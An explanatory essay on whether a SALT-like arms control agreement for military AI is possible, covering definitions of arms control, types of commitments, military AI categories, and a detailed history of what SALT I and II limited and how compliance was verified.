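# Prospects for a SALT-like arms control agreement on military AI, and why such agreements may be hollow

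## What would count as arms control for military AI?

Arms control is the practice of agreeing limits between rival states on the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. The best-known example is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap missile launchers and bombers during the 1970s. Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use in anything from supply depots to weapons that pick their own targets. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are deploying more and more of it, and a growing number of experts and practitioners want arms control for AI, according to War on the Rocks (2026), an online national security journal.

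Whether governments can achieve arms control for military AI depends partly on what counts as arms control. They use the word "agreement" both for a treaty with inspectors and for a sentence that two leaders endorse at a summit.

### Common interests between enemies

The standard account of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They observed that two hostile states always share some interests, since both would lose a nuclear war and both pay for the arms race. From this they drew three aims, which *Arms Control at a Crossroads* (Larsen and Smith, 2024) restates as making war less likely, less destructive if it comes, and less costly to prepare for.

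Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, describes the main mechanism by which people hope arms control will make war less likely. If each side's missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, whoever strikes first gains a large advantage. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to attack even if it would much rather have peace, because it fears that the enemy will attack if it waits. Making both sides' forces harder to destroy weakens that reason, even if the two sides dislike each other.

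On this argument, arms control need not reduce the number of weapons. Schelling wrote in the 1961 article *The Future of Arms Control* that it was not even clear that the level of armament would fall. Disarmament, by contrast, seeks to eliminate whole classes of weapons. Jervis notes that Americans in the 1950s tended to treat disarmament and military policy as opposites, and that Schelling and Halperin's contribution was to treat arms control as part of military policy. On their view, a general might favour an arms limit, like a new radar, because it makes the country safer.

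Michael Krepon, a historian of the field, collected several other definitions from the same period in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Henry Kissinger wanted a stable equilibrium between the two sides' retaliatory forces. Donald Brennan asked that the controls remove more danger than they add. Robert Bowie counted any agreement among powers that regulates some aspect of their military capability. Larsen and Smith's definition is close to Bowie's, but it also includes unilateral steps and unwritten cooperation. Many joint statements about military AI would qualify under a definition that broad, so the label would not be very informative. The narrower sense, an agreed limit, is more useful here because anyone who applies it has to say what the limit is.

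Rivals that agree to a limit also have to worry about cheating. Verification means gathering and judging evidence of whether the other side is keeping the agreement. A state can use its own satellites, radars and listening posts, as both superpowers did under SALT, or it can send inspectors. With either method, it may face a trade-off that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described, in which openness that reassures a rival about compliance can also show that rival where to attack. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) also discusses this trade-off.

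### Four kinds of commitment

A numerical limit lets each side keep its weapons but caps how many it may have. New START, the last treaty of this kind between the United States and Russia, allowed each of them 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Such a treaty depends on its counting rules. The negotiators counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, though a bomber can carry 16 to 20, because both sides normally keep bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on board to count. Each side was to check the other's numbers through satellites, data exchanges and 18 short-notice inspections a year. Russia suspended its implementation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

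A ban on a weapon goes further, since it reduces the permitted number to zero. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Members must also destroy any stocks they hold and deal with the plants that made them, as explained in *Chemical Weapons Convention* by the OPCW, which implements the treaty. A member that doubts another's compliance can request a surprise inspection, which the other has no right to refuse.

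Under a rule on use, states may own a weapon but promise not to use it, or not to use it in certain ways. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas and bacteriological methods in war. As Zanders (2026) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, it did not restrict acquiring or stockpiling them, but by delegitimising their use it laid the foundations for later bans on the weapons themselves. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared before ratifying that the Protocol would cease to be binding if any one country broke it, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use these weapons first.

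Treaties do not always fit into one class. The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it has no general ban on building them. It defines the weapon by its intended purpose rather than by the laser's power. The Protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which diplomats have been discussing autonomous weapons, so it is a precedent they can readily use.

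The remaining kind is the confidence-building measure, a step such as a hotline or an advance notification that reduces misunderstanding without limiting any weapons. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes these measures as planned procedures for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, reducing tension and building trust. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without either side giving up any missiles. The United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), sees a place for confidence-building measures in military AI but says they cannot replace arms control treaties. War on the Rocks classifies the channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 as a confidence-building measure.

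The US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are often confused with arms control. They may well slow the Chinese armed forces down, but the United States imposed them on China without any mutual limit.

### What military AI includes

Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine because it is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, developed mostly by private companies. It is "dual-use", meaning that it serves both civilian and military ends. They liken a ban on all military AI to nineteenth-century governments declaring "no industrialization". Those governments instead tried to regulate particular products of industry, such as submarines, aircraft and gas shells, while leaving engines and chemistry alone. The equivalent for AI would be to consider its military uses one at a time, and these differ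 a great deal in what a limit could apply to.

Decision support is software that sorts intelligence for commanders or proposes courses of action. The danger is in how people use the output. War on the Rocks recounts that in the spring of 2026 Washington and Beijing came close to war because of an intelligence report that AI had produced and that was false. Because there is no object to count or ban, a limit would have to be a rule on use that specifies which decisions a person must make and perhaps how much independent evidence that person needs. Compliance would happen inside a headquarters.

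Target identification software has the narrower job of picking out vehicles, buildings or people in sensor data and recommending them for attack. Here too a rule on use seems the natural form, though its terms would differ. It might specify which kinds of target the software may propose, or what checks a human must make before firing. The laws of war already require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions, so a new rule would have to add to those duties.

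An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The Turkish news channel Anews notes that many military drones fall outside this definition, because a remote pilot may make every decision about force, and that some autonomous weapons contain no AI. Because autonomous weapons are physical objects, negotiators have more options. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small anti-personnel drones could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever software they run, because a drone's size is visible, unlike its software. They also suggest rules for how uncrewed ships must behave near other vessels, since the other navy could observe that behavior itself.

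An AI system that breaks into networks has no airframe, and it can run on computers that do ordinary work the rest of the time. States might still agree to leave certain targets alone, or to warn each other about incidents. Washington and Moscow set a precedent for such warnings in 2013, when they extended the centres they had created for nuclear emergencies to cover cyber crises. In October 2016 Barack Obama used the link to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the US election.

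Nuclear command and control covers the sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. Of the military uses of AI, this one most obviously frightens both sides, and Lamberth and Scharre single it out as one where each side probably could not observe whether the other was complying with a restriction. A restriction would also be hard to word, because a promise that only humans will decide to launch does not cover AI that interprets radar data or drafts the options. A War on the Rocks article argues that these supporting roles can raise the risk of escalation even if no machine ever controls a weapon. A useful limit might need to cover them too.

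Armed forces can also use general-purpose models, the large systems behind commercial chatbots and coding agents, for most of the tasks above. A company may train such a model for civilian customers and later supply it to a ministry of defence, so a rule about weapons would not cover it. States can most plausibly measure compute, the processing power used to train a model. This makes general-purpose models the one area of military AI where numerical ceilings like SALT's come readily to mind, though any such ceiling would also apply to civilian industry.

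A single treaty is therefore unlikely to cover military AI. UNIDIR has argued that the UN talks on autonomous weapons cannot address the full range of risks from military uses of AI, even if they produce a binding treaty.

### Three tests

To judge an agreement, one can ask whether it states a specific limit, whether each side can check that the other keeps to that limit, and whether the agreement requires anyone to act differently. Lamberth and Scharre use much the same criteria to explain why past arms control worked or failed.

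An arms control agreement can fail because of its wording. Before the First World War, the European powers outlawed poison gas, but only gas released from projectiles. When Germany first used chlorine on a large scale, at Ypres, its troops released the gas from canisters, which the text technically allowed. A phrase such as "human control" is likely to cause worse problems unless the agreement specifies which human must do what, and when.

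Checking compliance does not always require inspectors. SALT had none, and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions have no formal inspections, though members must be open about destroying their stocks. Verification works if a state that suspects cheating can get evidence good enough to act on. Such evidence is harder to get for software than for missiles, partly because a government can alter a program after inspectors leave.

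Whether an agreement makes states change course is the hardest of the three questions to answer, because it depends on what they would have done otherwise. Sometimes the answer is clear. A country with a stockpile of nerve gas that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has to destroy it. It is also clear that a promise not to build something nobody wanted changes nothing. Most cases fall between these two, and judging them requires looking at budgets, plans and deployments as well as the text of the agreement.

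An agreement does not have to be legally binding to count as arms control. States have broken binding treaties, particularly in wartime, while informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which restricts exports of certain missiles, have had some success. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has little effect on whether arms control works, and that the fear of a rival responding in kind has much more. An agreement that fails the tests for arms control can still be worth signing. The 1963 hotline, for example, was sensible even though it set no limit on weapons.

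By early December 2026, no agreement on military AI had met all three tests. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find the agreement in any written statement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The UN talks on autonomous weapons had produced a mandate for two more years of work, but the legal form of any result was still undecided.

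## What did SALT limit, and how was it checked?

American and Soviet negotiators opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in November 1969. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against missiles, and the Interim Agreement restricted missile forces for five years. In 1979, Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, a fuller replacement for the Interim Agreement.

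The talks covered weapons that could hit one superpower's homeland from the other's territory or from the sea. Most were intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos or ballistic missiles in submarine launch tubes, and the rest were heavy bombers.

### Limits on defence

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to track incoming warheads and interceptor missiles to destroy them. Restricting these defences was a way to slow the arms race because each superpower deterred the other by keeping enough missiles to strike back after an attack. If the Soviet Union had put interceptors around all its cities, American planners would have had to assume that some of their surviving missiles would fail to get through, and they would have asked for more missiles to compensate. Soviet planners would have responded to an American defence in the same way. Neither government could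 sensibly accept a ceiling on its missiles while the other could build unlimited defences, because it could not know how many missiles would be enough.

The treaty's preamble calls limits on ABM systems "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". According to the official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, rated limits on Soviet defences as no less critical than the survival of American missiles before launch. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, declared on 9 May 1972 that the United States might have grounds to leave the ABM Treaty if the two sides failed to agree fuller limits on offensive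 weapons within five years.

The treaty let each side defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with at most 100 interceptors on 100 launchers in each. Their centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart to keep the two areas from merging into a regional defence.

Large ABM radars took years to build, so a country that had already spread them across its territory could have added interceptors fairly quickly. The negotiators therefore confined the ABM radars around a capital to six circles, none more than three kilometres across, and required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outward. They also barred both sides from testing air-defence missiles against ballistic missiles, and from developing ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. To allow for later inventions, they defined an ABM system by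 what it does and listed interceptors, launchers and radars only as its current components. If someone built a system on "other physical principles", the two governments would discuss how to limit it.

In its letter sending both agreements to Nixon, the Department of State (1972) explained that the United States would have to abandon an ABM complex it had begun near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. It could keep another near Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the Soviet Union could keep its system around Moscow. A 1974 protocol (United Nations Treaty Series) cut the allowance to one area each. The United States gave up its right to defend Washington, and the Soviet Union gave up its right to defend a silo field. When they signed the treaty in 1972, neither country had begun work on the site it gave up in 1974. The ABM Treaty had no end date and lasted until the United States withdrew in June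 2002.

### The Interim Agreement, article by article

In Article I of the Interim Agreement, as it appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), the two sides promised not to start building more fixed, land-based ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. They could finish those already under construction. The article gives no launcher totals. The United States had 1,054 launchers and was building none. The Soviet Union had about 1,618, including unfinished ones, according to an American estimate.

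Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light or older missiles into launchers for modern heavy ones. Washington wanted this limit because of the SS-9, the largest missile in the Soviet force, but the delegations never agreed on what "heavy" meant. On the last day the Americans announced their own definition, which the Soviet side did not accept, and the lack of an agreed definition led to a dispute within three years. The two sides did agree not to enlarge the dimensions of their silos by more than 10 to 15 per cent.

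Article III and a protocol covered submarines. The United States had 656 launch tubes on 41 submarines and could go up to 710 tubes on 44. The Soviet Union could go from 740 tubes to 950, on no more than 62 modern submarines. Each additional tube had to replace an older launcher, on land or at sea, and the owner had to start dismantling the old one by the time the new submarine began sea trials. The rule let both sides move missiles to sea while keeping their totals of land and sea launchers at 1,710 for the United States and roughly 2,358 for the Soviet Union.

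Article IV of the agreement let both sides modernise and replace their missiles and launchers. The Department of State told Nixon that the United States could therefore keep fitting its silos with Minuteman III missiles and its submarines with Poseidon missiles. Both missiles carried several warheads that could each strike a different target (MIRVs). The agreement did not limit warheads, and their numbers grew greatly during the decade.

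Articles V and VI dealt with checking compliance, and Article VII committed the two sides to further talks. Article VIII kept the agreement in force for five years unless a fuller one replaced it sooner. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

The agreement did not cover ICBMs on mobile launchers. The official commentary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* explains that the Americans wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify. The Soviet delegation replied that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply to them. The Americans dropped the proposal but announced that they would regard any deployment as inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

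### Why the Soviet Union got more launchers

The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 650 more launchers than the United States. The American government defended this partly by pointing to American advantages that the agreement did not count. According to estimates in briefing notes from Kissinger's office, the United States had about 450 B-52 bombers, while the Soviet Union had about 190 heavy bombers. The United States also had more warheads, and quieter submarines that could operate from bases closer to their targets. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office likewise attributes the unequal numbers to the American lead in technology.

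The negotiators left bombers out because they could not agree which aircraft to include. The Soviet Union wanted to count every American aircraft able to drop a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory, including tactical aircraft in Europe. It did not want to count its own medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe but not the United States. It also claimed the right to extra submarines to partly offset the submarines of America's NATO allies and American submarine bases abroad. The United States formally rejected that argument.

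The other reason was timing, because the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers and its next class of missile submarine would not be ready before 1978 even if it hurried. Soviet shipyards were turning out eight or nine missile submarines a year. Kissinger's staff calculated that without an agreement, the Soviet Union could have had 80 to 85 modern missile submarines within five years, carrying more than 1,000 missiles. In *Press Conference by Henry Kissinger* (1973), a transcript published by the European history archive CVCE, Kissinger denied having accepted inferiority, arguing that the United States could not have closed the gap in those five years anyway.

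Senator Henry Jackson complained that the agreements froze the United States at a four-to-one disadvantage in missile payload, the weight that missiles can carry, while leaving the Soviet Union free to multiply its warheads, according to documents from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The agreement locked in the Soviet advantage in launchers, but the American advantage in warheads would last only until Soviet engineers caught up. Kissinger's staff had expected this criticism, but their answer was sound only for a short agreement. Kissinger similarly said in 1973 that numbers acceptable for five years would mean something different in a permanent treaty.

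### Checking from outside

Article V called each side's satellites, radars and listening posts "national technical means of verification", a phrase that The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* describes as a euphemism for spy satellites.

According to a CIA history, satellite photographs showed where weapons and test ranges were and what they looked like. This was enough to check much of the Interim Agreement. Article I banned digging new silos, and analysts could look for the excavation. They could also count a submarine's launch tubes while a shipyard was fitting it out, so the American delegation stressed that the rule against concealment applied to submarines in port.

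Radars tracked missiles during test flights. They could show a missile releasing several warheads from its "bus", the stage that aims them one after another, even when the test took place entirely over Soviet territory.

Intercepted test signals revealed features of a missile that were harder to see. A missile under test radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, back to its engineers. By recording these signals from launch to re-entry, analysts could estimate the missile's throw-weight, the total weight of the warheads and related equipment it can deliver. The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether* describes one American listening post, a CIA station called TACKSMAN on a mountain in north-eastern Iran. Testing was hard to avoid, because a new weapon needed 20 to 30 tests before its owner could consider it reliable, as Harold Brown, the US defense secretary, told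 the Senate. He also told the Senate that the United States could monitor enough of these tests.

Verification depended on each government leaving the other's spying equipment alone. Article V forbade interference with national technical means, so neither side could, for example, attack a satellite monitoring the agreement. It also forbade deliberate concealment that impeded verification. But neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always assembled submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

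Evidence from satellites and radars could still be ambiguous, so in December 1972 the two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance. Each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and advisers, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. They also exchanged information voluntarily and worked out how to dismantle surplus weapons. Lowenthal (1982) explains in *The START Proposal* that a government that raised a complaint had to negotiate the outcome, because the commission heard no evidence and gave no verdicts.

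The commission's meetings were private. In the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, said this privacy made the exchanges fairly candid. A State Department report printed with the hearing describes one case. In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile fields, which would have violated Article I if they were for ICBMs. The Soviet side replied that they were hardened launch-control posts. As more intelligence arrived, the Americans came to agree, and they closed the matter in early 1977. The United States had detected the silos early enough, but it needed years of further observation and discussion to be sure of their purpose.

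The Soviet Union also complained that the United States was hiding Minuteman silos from its satellites. American crews were covering the silos with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet to keep out bad weather during construction. The United States insisted that it was concealing nothing, but it cut the size of the shelters by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979. SALT II then prohibited any silo shelter that impeded verification.

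### Why SALT counted launchers

Lowenthal, writing for the Congressional Research Service, attributes the decision to limit launchers partly to what each side could monitor. Silos are large and fixed, while missiles are built indoors and can be stored out of sight. Analysts could detect raw materials arriving at a missile plant and workers changing shifts, but they could not tell what the plant had made unless they saw it leave. Warheads were even harder to count, because once a missile was in its silo, only a physical inspection could reliably establish how many it carried. Lowenthal thought the Soviet Union would probably refuse such inspections and the United States might too.

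A government could also destroy a launcher in a way the other side could see. Crews removed a silo's cables, cut its power, blew it up and filled the hole with earth. On a submarine, they could cut out the section that held the missile tubes and weld the rest of the hull back together. If a treaty had limited missiles but left surplus silos standing, a government could have hidden spare missiles and loaded them later.

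Counting launchers could understate how many missiles a country was able to fire. The Soviet SS-17 and SS-18 missiles rose out of their silos before their engines fired, which left the silos fit for reuse. American intelligence agencies disagreed about how quickly crews could reload a silo. SALT II therefore banned rapid-reload systems and the storage of surplus missiles at launch sites.

The larger weakness was that a launcher counted as one whether its missile carried one warhead or ten. According to Kissinger's office, the United States tried to limit the testing and deployment of MIRVs during SALT I. The Soviets proposed limiting production and deployment instead, but without the on-site inspection that Washington thought such a limit would need. The two sides reached no agreement on MIRVs.

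### Vladivostok and SALT II

In June 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev agreed that the next agreement could restrict the quality of weapons as well as their number, and that national technical means had to be adequate to verify it. Kissinger told reporters that any limit on MIRVs would have to meet that requirement.

Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, each side could have up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers in total, of which up to 1,320 could have MIRVs. Including bombers made equal totals easier to accept, since the American lead in bombers partly offset the Soviet lead in missiles.

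Turning the outline into a treaty took more than four years. The official commentary from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) identifies cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber as the unresolved issues. According to the Office of the Historian, Carter sought significantly deeper reductions in March 1977, but Brezhnev refused to discard the Vladivostok agreement. The treaty they signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979 set four ceilings, each covering a subset of the weapons counted under the one before. The totals below come from the numbers each side declared that day, which are published with the treaty text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*.

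| What SALT II limited | Ceiling | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, submarine launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 from 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers for ICBMs with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |

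To reach 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 launchers or bombers and the United States 33. Both countries were below the ceilings for MIRVs and could keep adding more.

The negotiators still needed a way to tell which missiles had MIRVs. They agreed that if a side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type would count as carrying them. Lowenthal gives the rule's slogan as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The rule mattered for the Soviet SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, which had flown both with one warhead and with several. Similarly, if a side had tested a type of launcher with such missiles, all launchers of that type counted. Each side could now apply the limit by watching test flights, without knowing what was inside any particular silo.

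The treaty also limited the number of warheads per missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing type of ICBM with more warheads than it had already carried in a test, which for the SS-18 was ten. During a test, each manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead counted towards the limit, even if the missile released nothing. The number counted in tests could be higher than the number a missile carried when deployed. The United States had tested Minuteman III with seven warheads but deployed it with no more than three, and it promised to keep to three. Lowenthal doubted that either side would accept such a promise under much lower ceilings, where cheating would bring a larger advantage.

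Aircraft needed a different rule because the same airframe can serve as a bomber or a tanker. An aircraft of a heavy bomber type was excluded from the count only if it had "functionally related observable differences", visible features that showed it could not do a bomber's job. The Soviet Union agreed to give 31 tankers such features within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

Other limits required finer measurement. Each side could introduce only one new type of ICBM, and a missile counted as new if its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight differed from an existing type by more than five per cent. Checking this required telemetry. The treaty let each side encrypt its test signals except where doing so impeded verification, but it did not specify which signals the other side needed. A government that thought the other had encrypted too much could complain to the commission.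 *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a critical study from the period, argued that nobody could verify a five per cent change because American estimates of the volume of existing Soviet ICBMs were uncertain by about ten per cent. The United States had also lost its listening posts in Iran after the 1979 revolution. These were serious problems for the limits on missile size but much less so for the launcher totals, since counting silos did not require telemetry.

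The ceilings did not cover the Soviet Backfire bomber. Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range or build it faster, and confirmed that production would not exceed 30 a year. A protocol, due to expire at the end of 1981, postponed deployment of mobile ICBMs and of long-range cruise missiles based on land or at sea.

### Observed but never ratified

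Carter sent SALT II to the Senate on 22 June 1979. It faced organised opposition there, including a letter from 19 senators expressing serious concerns. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and on 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay the floor debate. The Senate never voted on the treaty. Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned against it, did not revive it.

The two governments nevertheless kept to much of it. They had continued to observe the Interim Agreement after it expired in October 1977, and Reagan promised not to undercut SALT II as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. Because the treaty never came into force, the Soviet Union did not make the cuts to 2,250. The ceilings on MIRVs still affected some decisions. In 1985 Reagan ordered the navy to dismantle an older missile submarine as a new one began sea trials, which kept the United States under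 the limit of 1,200 launchers for missiles with MIRVs. The treaty's term ran out at the end of that year. In May 1986 Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would no longer be bound by the SALT limits, and in November it exceeded the ceiling of 1,320 by putting another B-52 with cruise missiles into service.

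## Why did the superpowers sign, and how far did SALT restrain them?

Historians give four main explanations of SALT. The superpowers may have wanted a stable nuclear balance, or they may have wanted to preserve their joint dominance of the world. Each may have hoped to gain an edge over the other, or both may have found the arms race too expensive. How well SALT worked depends partly on why they signed it. If Nixon and Brezhnev meant to stop the arms race, they failed, because both sides added thousands of warheads in the 1970s. If Nixon meant to move the race into areas where the United States was ahead, many of those warheads were part of his plan.

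### What the two governments wanted

The stability explanation follows Schelling's theory. Kissinger gave a version of it in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* (1983), arguing that similar numbers of missiles would remove the temptation to strike first. The 1972 agreements fit this well. Cameron points out in *What History Can Teach* (2020) that the Interim Agreement froze launchers at approximate parity and the ABM Treaty left both countries open to retaliation. Some of the officials also believed in the theory. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), traces the idea of an ABM treaty to President Lyndon Johnson and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, who wanted to avoid an expensive race in defences and to convince Moscow that building more missiles was futile. Under Nixon, Secretary of State William Rogers and the chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, argued for banning ABM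 systems altogether.

Nixon's own statements are weak evidence for this explanation. After the Moscow summit he told Congress that the agreements limited a "wasteful and dangerous" arms race. But on 6 May 1972, twenty days before the signing, he had told Kissinger by telephone that he "couldn't care less about" SALT, according to a transcript quoted in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016).

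Cameron thinks Washington and Moscow were trying to preserve their joint dominance. During the 1960s both worried that West Germany might build nuclear weapons, that poorer countries would follow China in testing them, and that their own allies were becoming harder to manage. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 dealt directly with the spread of nuclear weapons. The evidence for this motive is weaker for SALT, which limited only the superpowers' own forces, and Cameron accepts that unrest at home had the most direct effect on Nixon's approach.

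Concern for allies helps explain why the United States kept improving its weapons during the talks. American presidents had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons, and they feared that nobody would believe the promise if the Soviet Union caught up in technology as well as launchers. Nixon told his National Security Council that "to our allies and the public, appearances matter."

On Maurer's account, American officials used SALT to restrain the Soviet Union where it was strong while the United States pressed ahead where it led. The best evidence concerns missile defence. In March 1969 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird proposed Safeguard, an ABM system with a dozen sites. That August the Senate split 50–50 over it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote saved it. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would pay for only about two sites, so they began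 to support a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same level. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and Moscow accepted low limits in principle. Laird and Packard then came to think Congress might fund four sites, and in 1971 the Pentagon began asking for a treaty that allowed the United States four sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued over unequal numbers for most of a year before Nixon settled for equal ones.

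American officials thought about offensive missiles in much the same way. According to the American *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), the Interim Agreement "interrupts the momentum of Soviet programs" without restricting American work on MIRVs. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer quotes Laird assuring Nixon that the United States "can still keep ahead" under SALT I, because it could make its Minuteman missiles more accurate at a very small price. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) attributes this competitive reading of SALT to several recent scholars.

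Laird changed course because of Congress, so the same evidence supports the view that money and domestic politics pushed Washington to sign. The Vietnam War had turned many Americans against military spending, and Nixon learned from the fight over Safeguard how hard it would be to fund new weapons if the Soviet build-up continued. By late 1970 he had achieved little on Vietnam or China. Cameron argues that the White House sped up the arms talks because it needed a success somewhere. The two governments announced the framework for SALT I in May 1971 and signed the agreements in 1972, the year Nixon ran for re-election.

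Historians know much less about what Moscow wanted, and Maurer calls the evidence limited and mixed. One clue is that Soviet leaders became interested in arms control as their missile numbers approached the American total. They had rejected an American proposal for a freeze in 1964, when they were far behind. When Johnson met the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in the summer of 1967, Kosygin avoided the subject whenever Johnson raised it. Cameron cites the historian Vladislav Zubok's view that Soviet leaders hoped to turn their growing military power into diplomatic standing.

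These explanations can all be partly true, because the officials who negotiate and approve a treaty want different things from it. Smith and Rogers got immediate limits on missile defence. Laird and Packard got one working site, freedom to continue research, and a clause letting the United States withdraw. But the wish for stability alone cannot explain SALT I, because a president whose main aim was to make a first strike less attractive would have tried hard to stop MIRVs.

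### How warheads multiplied under a fixed ceiling

The American force of 1,710 launchers illustrates the effect of counting launchers rather than warheads. Suppose each launcher starts with a missile that can hit one target. The air force then puts Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, into 550 silos, and the navy puts Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, into 496 submarine tubes.

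| American launchers | Number | Warheads before | Warheads after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos converted to Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Tubes converted to Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Other silos | 504 | 504 | 504 |
| Other submarine tubes | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | 7,274 |

The number of warheads would more than quadruple, but the number of launchers would not change, so the United States would stay within the Interim Agreement.

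These are close to the real numbers. *To MIRV or Not to MIRV* gives 550 as the original Minuteman III force, and Nuclear Companion's *Poseidon C-3 Missile Deployment 1971-1991* counts 496 Poseidon missiles on 31 submarines by 1978. The total, 1,046, is the number of launchers for MIRVed missiles that the United States declared when it signed SALT II. A list in Hansard (1980), the record of the British Parliament, gives the same three warheads per Minuteman III and ten per Poseidon, though in practice some Minuteman IIIs carried only two. The Polaris missiles in the other tubes released several warheads at a single target, so the table counts each missile as one warhead.

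The United States had deployed its first Minuteman IIIs in 1970 and its first Poseidons in 1971, according to *The Origin of MIRV*, so the conversion was already under way when Nixon signed. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s with larger missiles, including the SS-19, which could carry six warheads, and the SS-18, which could carry ten. Kieninger writes that the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) notes that SALT I did not constrain these MIRVs and that SALT II limited them only moderately.

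Estimates of the totals depend on what one counts. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles permitted under SALT I amounted to about 5,900 warheads for the United States and 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The Soviet force in service was smaller. CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* lists 1,527 ICBM launchers and 516 submarine launchers in operation on 1 October 1972. None of the missiles had MIRVs yet, so they could strike only about 2,000 separate targets.

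In December 1980 the British defence secretary, Francis Pym, said the United States had about 9,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 8,500 (Hansard, 1980). He included bombs carried by aircraft and assumed that every missile carried its maximum load. Comparing his figures with Haig's therefore exaggerates the growth in American warheads, because the United States had a large bomber force. The Soviet Union had few heavy bombers, so most of its increase must have come from missiles.

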